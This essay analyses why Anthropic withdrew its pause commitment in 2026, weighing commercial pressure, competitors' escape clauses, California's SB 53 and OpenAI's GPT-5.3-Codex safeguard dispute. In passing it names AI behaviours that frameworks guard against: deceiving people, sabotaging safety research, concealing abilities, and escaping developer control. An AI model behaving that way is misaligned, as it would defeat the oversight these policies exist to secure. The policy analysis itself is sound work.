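Karnofsky provides the best evidence that cost affected how Anthropic assessed its models. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new policy the next month, and says he takes significant responsibility for the result. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. These thresholds covered help to state weapons programmes and dramatically faster AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models crossed them. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this protection in time without halting development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

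Anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have set off a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company while doing the public little discernible good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wrote that he had felt the pressure and wished the company were not in that position.

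This admission is credible because companies seldom volunteer that their incentives bear on their own risk assessments, and it does nothing for Anthropic's reputation as a careful tester. But Karnofsky also uses the pressure to argue for the new policy, so he has reason to dwell on the harm done by the rule he wants to remove. His assurance that the judgments stayed reasonable deserves less weight than his report of the pressure, because he was advising on the policy at the time and was under that pressure himself. When test results are ambiguous, several conclusions are defensible, and a person can lean towards the convenient one without noticing.

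The pressure Karnofsky describes grew with the severity of what a threshold would trigger. Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 requirements and adopted them as a precaution, but his complaint concerns thresholds that required a halt. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers one. In November, the company admitted to investors that it had met its AI research threshold. This is consistent with his expectation but only suggestive, because the company had redefined the threshold since dropping its promise to pause.

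Removing the consequence also removed the protection it was meant to provide. Some of the pressure remains, because a Risk Report that described a dangerous model would still worry customers, investors and regulators.

Karnofsky's reasoning also makes the two accounts harder to separate. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain" because, he says, expensive rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work and distract the people who do it, not because he values business goals in themselves. So a safeguard's commercial cost counts against it even for someone who cares only about safety. An outsider who sees only the resulting decisions cannot tell whether the company was protecting its revenue or its ability to reduce risk.

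### Escape clauses

Careless competitors were a familiar worry in 2023, and the first proposals already included an exception to address it. METR's proposal, which Karnofsky helped to write, allowed a cautious developer to keep scaling only if it believed that the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

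Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception in a footnote. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the clause in its second version to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nevertheless opened with the promise to pause, in a sentence with no exception for rivals.

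OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if it confirmed that another developer had produced a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer.

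These clauses weaken the collective-action argument as an explanation of the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic worries most about a careless competitor close behind, and the old policy already allowed the company to relax its safeguards in that case. It could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause if such a rival threatened to overtake it.

Karnofsky considered this but leaned against it. He thought using the clause at the last moment would not alarm anyone enough to make them act, and would teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He also wanted staff to start working towards achievable goals at once, instead of following two incompatible plans. Williams and Freund add that a company relying on the clause would have an incentive to argue that its model increased the risk only slightly, even if untrue.

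These objections are reasonable, but they concern when to make the exception and how to do so honestly. They do not show that the old policy would have forced Anthropic to stop while a reckless competitor overtook it. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to conclude that its own model called for the stronger safeguards, then explain publicly why it was going ahead without them. By rewriting the policy, it avoided making that announcement about a particular model. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report must still explain a decision to go ahead with a high-risk model, but the decision no longer breaks a stated rule.

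### A prediction from 2024

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted such a change in July 2024, writing that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and profit-seeking investors can supply. These backers will not risk billions of dollars on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons. Even a company founded to promote safety must therefore behave as if it were maximising profit, or its backers will take their money and computing power elsewhere.

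Their main example was the 2023 attempt by OpenAI's board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, came close to taking over much of the company's staff and resources within hours, and the board gave way. Hermle and Leicht also pointed out that no outsider could enforce a scaling policy, and that Meta, which had none at the time, had not suffered commercially or politically as a result. They concluded that such a policy lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to.

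They correctly predicted that Anthropic would drop its most expensive promise before it fell due. If Karnofsky's description of a long and effortful process is accurate, they were wrong to expect that this would be easy. The policies have survived, and more companies have adopted them. A company that abandons a public promise risks looking untrustworthy to its employees, partners and regulators, so it has some reason to keep even expensive promises.

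Their prediction is also weak evidence of motive, because a sincere developer persuaded by the collective-action argument would have dropped the same promise. Evidence for the mechanism they described would be an investor or a supplier of computing power pressing for the change, but Gallagher does not identify one. She relies on Karnofsky's account, which describes pressure from what the company's own rules would require.

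The behaviour of other companies fits the commercial account better. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, although Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026, Google upgraded a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where the older Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those it had run on the older model, and later said it had run additional ones.

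Neither company argued that a delay would have made the world less safe. The simplest explanation is that both wanted to release a product. This is an inference, since neither said so and Google said its extra tests had confirmed that the model was safe.

### What competition does not explain

Competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promises in its first policy in September 2023. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back a powerful model in the summer of 2022 because he was worried about its risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic knew when it published the policy that caution could put it behind its competitors. Because competitive pressure was present throughout, it cannot by itself explain why the company changed its policy in February 2026.

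A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause at a distant threshold. By early 2026, however, Anthropic's leaders thought they might reach the threshold within two years, and the company had much more to lose by stopping. Gallagher puts its annual revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion. The timing therefore suggests that competition mattered because the company might soon have to pause. This is compatible with either motive, since a sincere company also has more reason to examine a promise it may soon have to keep.

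Futurism suggests a more immediate commercial motive. In the week of the rewrite, US officials were reportedly threatening to end Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But the dispute was over Anthropic's insistence that the military not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and loosening the rules on pausing would not have settled it. If anything, Anthropic was risking a large contract to keep a restriction. Karnofsky had also begun pushing for the revision a year before the rewrite.

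Anthropic also kept other expensive safeguards, including the ASL-3 classifiers, which inconvenience paying customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine decisions that Amodei says hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He wrote that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He estimated that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyber abilities at the time, so no written rule required the delay.

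Amodei wrote the list himself to answer a critic. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have held back its best model for four months. The more plausible commercial account is that Anthropic will sacrifice revenue for safety as long as it keeps its place at the frontier. This is almost the same as the collective-action account, because Amodei believes Anthropic can influence the industry only from the frontier.

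Some of what Anthropic left out of version 3.0 is harder to explain by either account. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These measures would have cost relatively little and given competitors no significant advantage. The collective-action argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it does not apply to promises like these.

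The argument predicts conditional promises to delay, like the two in version 3.0. But Karnofsky regards these two as signals of intent with little upside or downside as written, partly because Anthropic cannot easily find out how well its competitors are protected.

### Limits that bind everyone

In the autumn of 2026, developers had a chance to show what they would accept collectively. In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, expressed support. AI company employees also called for a coordinated slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", though the letter does not commit their employers to anything.

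The executives gave up very little by endorsing a slowdown. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators can make a company's claims more trustworthy, but they do not slow it down. In the pledges that ANI reported, neither man limited how fast his own company would work. Anthropic later joined several other developers in an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, which was also voluntary.

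Amodei was more specific on 30 November, in a second essay with the same title. He called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with the same access as employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would apply to every company a rule close to the commitment that Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier.

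In another proposal, Amodei asked for a longer delay from all developers than he would impose on Anthropic alone. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, while for legislation he suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company that believes delay is worthwhile but dangerous to undertake alone.

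At the same time, he announced that Anthropic was postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the company's delays costly. Hermle and Leicht would have expected investors to object, but Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay with no end date.

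A company that asks for binding limits may still be unwilling to accept them. It can safely support a law that it does not expect to pass, and a leading company can benefit from a rule that slows the competitors behind it. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic had done less to obtain regulation than its own reasoning required.

A leaked AI bill that Anthropic drafted gives some idea of what the company would support in practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the bill as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The bill leaked before Amodei's November essay, so it may not reflect his later position.

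Amodei also calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so he would consider a rule that bound only American companies dangerous if it slowed them for longer than about that.

A law that blocked models at capability thresholds would also be limited by the weakness of the tests. Legislators could address this by adopting Anthropic's old default, which required the developer to show that a model was below the threshold. WPXI does not report whether Amodei would accept that burden of proof, which would determine much of the cost to Anthropic.

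## The case that developers wanted to avoid binding legal commitments

The law that Amodei called for in November would block dangerous models whatever their makers had promised. California already has a weaker kind of law, which requires the largest developers to follow whatever safety framework they publish and so gives them a reason to promise less. If a developer writes that it will stop training within a day when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and then takes a week, it has broken the law. If it had written only that it would "take appropriate measures", a prosecutor would struggle to show that a week was too long. Because the company chooses the wording, its lawyers will tend to favour the vaguer version, even if nobody there intends to behave any worse.

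If developers moved away from fixed thresholds to avoid binding legal commitments, their wording should have loosened mainly in the documents that the law covers, and mainly once they expected the law to apply.

### What the laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or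 serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and applying mitigations based on those assessments. The company itself chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this a "very light-touch approach".

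A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. But the company can change the framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval, even to weaken it. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

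SB 53, codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their "management of catastrophic risk". Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that breaks its own rules by honest mistake could still face a penalty.

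New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

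The European rules also seem to discourage vague thresholds. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, though METR cautions that the two may not match throughout. A company using the template defines risk tiers by what its models can do, attaches mitigations to each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers. It can hardly make those estimates without describing the tiers specifically enough for someone to check. California can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, whereas under rules like those in METR's template, a vague threshold would itself be a defect.

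### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic wrote that the FCF would be its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy. From 1 January 2026, Anthropic could face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking a rule in the FCF, but not solely for breaking one in the RSP.

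The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, regards this as the clearest case of a developer avoiding a binding commitment. Gallagher, who writes for the group, calls Anthropic's FCF "significantly thinner" than its RSP and says the FCF defines risk tiers without binding mitigations. She argues that the FCF is enforceable but promises little, while nobody could enforce the more detailed promises in the RSP.

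| | RSP version 2.2, in force in December 2025 | FCF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations as an ability under study | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; loss of control |
| What follows a crossing | Required Safeguards, with interim measures or a pause if they are late | An "approach to mitigations", in Anthropic's words; nothing binding, according to Gallagher |
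| Penalty for a breach | None under SB 53 for the breach itself | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic and Gallagher describe the FCF differently, but both descriptions could be accurate. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches mitigation, and a company can do this thoroughly without promising any particular safeguard. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic wrote a document that met the legal requirement and committed the company to little else. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the FCF.

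Anthropic said that the RSP reflects what it believes best practices should be, even where they go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic gave a more specific reason why it would deal with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas the California definition begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar mismatch with the law, since it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

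This justifies having two documents, because a policy that Anthropic wrote with extinction in mind would leave out risks that California requires it to cover, but it is a poor reason to leave firm safeguards out of the legal one. By December 2025, Anthropic had been operating its ASL-3 protections for seven months, and in February it promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors did. It could have written the same promise into the FCF with little extra effort. If it did not, as Gallagher's description implies, the most likely reason is that its lawyers did not want a penalty attached to every lapse in a complicated system of classifiers and security controls.

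Keeping the RSP out of the law's reach may also have helped Anthropic to promise more. A company is more willing to set ambitious goals if missing one is embarrassing but not illegal. Some of Anthropic's February additions to the RSP fit this reading, such as the public roadmap of goals it expects to be difficult. But Anthropic also withdrew its most demanding promise, the pause, in the new version, so the freedom to go beyond the law did little to preserve it.

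### Whether the law explains the loosened policy

SB 53 required Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which never included the pause commitment. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the duty to comply took effect. If it had kept the commitment and later broken it, it would not have violated that duty. Anthropic had already largely dealt with any worry it had about enforcement when it named the FCF as its compliance document in December.

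If Anthropic had instead made the RSP its legal framework under SB 53, it would have had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days of dropping the pause commitment in February. It published a new policy and an explanation anyway, so the law would have added almost nothing. In its December announcement, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly". The law makes quiet changes harder, but a company can still weaken its policy if it is willing to announce the change.

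The legal explanation is most plausible under the wider rule on false statements, which covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk, including in the RSP. Anthropic could violate the rule by saying that it was meeting its ASL-3 standard when it knew that it was not. A promise about the future is harder to judge. If Anthropic sincerely meant to pause and later changed its mind, the promise was not false when made. If its leaders had already decided not to pause, leaving the promise on the website could mislead the public about how the company managed risk.

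Karnofsky, at least, had come to doubt that the promise was worth keeping. From January 2026, a cautious lawyer could have advised the company to stop publishing a promise it might not keep. A company following that advice would have been trying to make its policy more accurate, not to escape a duty. There is no direct evidence that anyone gave this advice, and Karnofsky began pushing for the revision months before the governor signed SB 53.

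The false-statement rule might also discourage companies from talking about danger at all. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, one commenter argued that silence is the safest way to avoid a misleading statement. The summary's author replied that companies cannot stay silent, because the law requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter answered that companies still have an incentive to stay silent in voluntary publications, such as interviews and blog posts.

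In version 3.0 of its voluntary RSP, Anthropic promised to say more, whereas this argument implies that it should have said less after January. It promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, and to keep its practices in line with the mitigations described in each report or track and report noteworthy departures. Each report contains many statements about catastrophic risk that the Attorney General could examine. A company mainly concerned with reducing its exposure to SB 53 would have been unlikely to volunteer them.

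The law also does little to explain which promises Anthropic loosened. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes by unsupervised AI and loss of control, but not the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic could have left that subject out of its compliance framework, and its summary of the FCF does not list it. Yet it was in the AI research thresholds that Anthropic loosened the definition, the link to tests and the link to consequences together. Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and before anyone had proposed SB 53. Developers may have expected some law eventually, particularly in Europe, but that is a weak explanation for why Anthropic made this change when it did.

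### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in February 2026 showed how much a framework's wording can matter once a law applies to it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model. It wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High capability in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI chose this designation as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

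The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for protection against misaligned behaviour when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. Such behaviour includes deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and concealing abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added these protections before release. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

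OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

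Several people who had read the framework disagreed that it was ambiguous, including Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither changed its plan before the release nor admitted to departing from it. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing it enforced strictly.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI assumed that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity when it could not show that it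 had, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy when it could not measure this definitively. If it had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the extra safeguards would have been required under either reading of the rule.

An ambiguous framework gives a company some protection under SB 53. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to establish what OpenAI's framework required and then show that OpenAI had not done it. OpenAI also explained its interpretation in the safety report, which would help it argue that any misleading statement was made in good faith, though that defence does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework.

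The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but could not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, but it will be anonymised, so it may not identify the companies involved.

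The dispute partly supports the legal explanation, because it shows that loose wording is useful to a developer accused of breaking its own rules. But OpenAI published the disputed framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so it is unlikely to have made the wording ambiguous to evade that law. The dispute is more likely to influence what developers write next. OpenAI got into difficulty because readers thought a safeguard was unconditional, so any company that followed the argument has a reason to spell out its conditions more narrowly in its next framework.

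### Small fines and calls for regulation

The penalties in SB 53 are too small to explain much on their own. Anthropic, with annual revenue of nearly $20 billion, was taking in the maximum penalty of $1 million about every 26 minutes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and added the exemption for statements in good faith. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model that caused serious harm, and up to 30% for repeat offences. It covered models costing more than $100 million, so even a first fine could have exceeded $10 million.

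A lawsuit would do a company more harm than the fine alone. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents, and a finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would damage its reputation, especially if it competes on safety, as Anthropic does. SB 53 also does not specify how to count violations, so a lapse that lasted for months might count as more than one. However, the law may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

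Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it and three other industry groups demanded amendments. In its endorsement, Anthropic said one benefit of the bill was that developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Three months later, it placed its own most detailed commitments in a document that those penalties did not cover. The endorsement is still weak evidence against a general wish to avoid legal duties. It is weak because Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed.

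The federal law that Anthropic had proposed earlier in 2025 was also modest. It would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework or to punish employees who raise concerns. The summary that Anthropic published in December includes no penalty for breaking the framework itself, whereas SB 53 penalizes developers both for lying about compliance and for failing to comply.

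By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that its new proposal would require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. It covered automated AI research as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures. That position is hard to reconcile with the leaked bill that Mowshowitz criticised for overriding so many state laws. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was also pressing for mandatory national safety rules.

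A developer can sincerely want such laws and still write its own SB 53 framework as loosely as it can. SB 53 holds each company to the standard it writes for itself, so a company that makes precise promises takes on legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. A common standard would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic's support for binding regulation is therefore consistent with both the collective-action argument and the charge that the company kept its enforceable promises to a minimum. It is evidence against the simpler charge that developers want no binding limits at all.

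Loose frameworks may also weaken later laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones modelled on industry practice had become law. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If legislators keep basing their standards on what leading companies already do, a company that weakens its voluntary policy also lowers the standard that a future law is likely to impose on everyone.

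## The case that the original commitments were badly designed

Karnofsky agrees that laws tend to follow what companies already do, and this is part of his case for the revision. He argues that legislators will readily require a safeguard that developers have shown to be practical, but hardly ever one that nobody has put in place. A promise that no company can keep therefore does little for regulation, however strict it sounds. He thinks Anthropic's original policy was full of such promises, and his main stated reason for the revision is "learning from design flaws and making improvements".

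### Goals that staff can reach

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a dangerous ability and asked what protection would keep the risk low, without asking whether it could build that protection in time. Karnofsky promoted this approach in 2023 because, he says, he assumed that companies knew their own limits and would object to anything impossible. He also thought that some requirements might prove easier than they looked, and that if time ran out, people would "figure something out". He did not expect staff and outsiders to treat the requirements as hard promises that Anthropic could barely revise.

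He now believes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will finish a 5K faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Impossible goals can also do harm, because staff neglect more useful work to pursue them, or meet a goal's wording while ignoring its purpose.

Karnofsky also complains that Anthropic used one document to tell the world what safe AI development would require, assess the risk from its own models, and set targets for its staff. In version 3.0 he split these into recommendations for the industry, Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

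### Classifiers and model weights

Karnofsky's best example of a goal that worked is the misuse part of ASL-3. Anthropic's researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. After the classifiers were built, engineers had to fit them into live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sell access to the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done all this without something like the RSP, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

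The security half of ASL-3 went less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing model weights they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without its main new measure, which limited how much data could leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from routine security.

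Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when staff turned to the next level, protection from state-backed hackers. He says they could either try measures that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. Like Anthropic, he cites RAND's view that its highest security level is "currently not possible", and he adds that RAND expects reaching it to require help from the national security community. That level is above the one Anthropic gave up, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks the company could have kept out state-backed hackers in time only by nearly halting development, so by "unachievable" he means unachievable at the speed Anthropic wanted to work.

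Anthropic has since made some progress on the kind of security that Karnofsky called daunting and abstract. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would slow its work, had begun using some of the necessary controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on physical security. These measures are still far from enough to withstand a determined state, but the progress supports Karnofsky's claim that staff get further with small, concrete projects. It also suggests that the old goal was less hopeless than he thought.

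### Whether the promise was ever firm

Some of the harshest critics accept that the policy was badly designed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company presented the policy as a commitment, benefited from the trust this earned, and should now answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collected this and many other reactions. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Critics on LessWrong wrote that some people had made career decisions because of the policy, and argued that it was never a commitment if Anthropic could rewrite it at will.

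The original text supports the critics. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" if its abilities outran its safeguards. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited that passage to rebuke someone who had said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger now says he was only describing the conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. Habryka does not accuse Karnofsky of misleading anyone, and says Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment.

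Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault, which makes his account the most telling evidence. He also said that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was, so staff may have sincerely understood the term differently.

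Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. He also denies that it could rewrite the policy at will, saying that this revision took a year of hard work.

A promise that a company can revise still has some value if the company follows it until publishing a new one, because it cannot then quietly ignore the promise. Thomas says Anthropic has kept to this. But the right to revise weakens a promise to pause, which matters only when pausing would hurt the business, and that is when the company has most reason to revise it. Mowshowitz points out that the only thing enforcing the policy was the anger Anthropic would face for breaking it. Karnofsky regards the same anger as a problem, because it discouraged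 the company from fixing mistakes. He spent a year on the revision, which shows that the commitment was strong enough to delay the change but not to prevent it.

### Three options, and a fourth

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying the policy more closely, they took a more positive view. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

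- Keep the promise and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
- Keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, despite the temptation to play down the risk.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

The new measures also helped to persuade Williams and Freund. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and they write that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund still fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, and they think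 the overall effect depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

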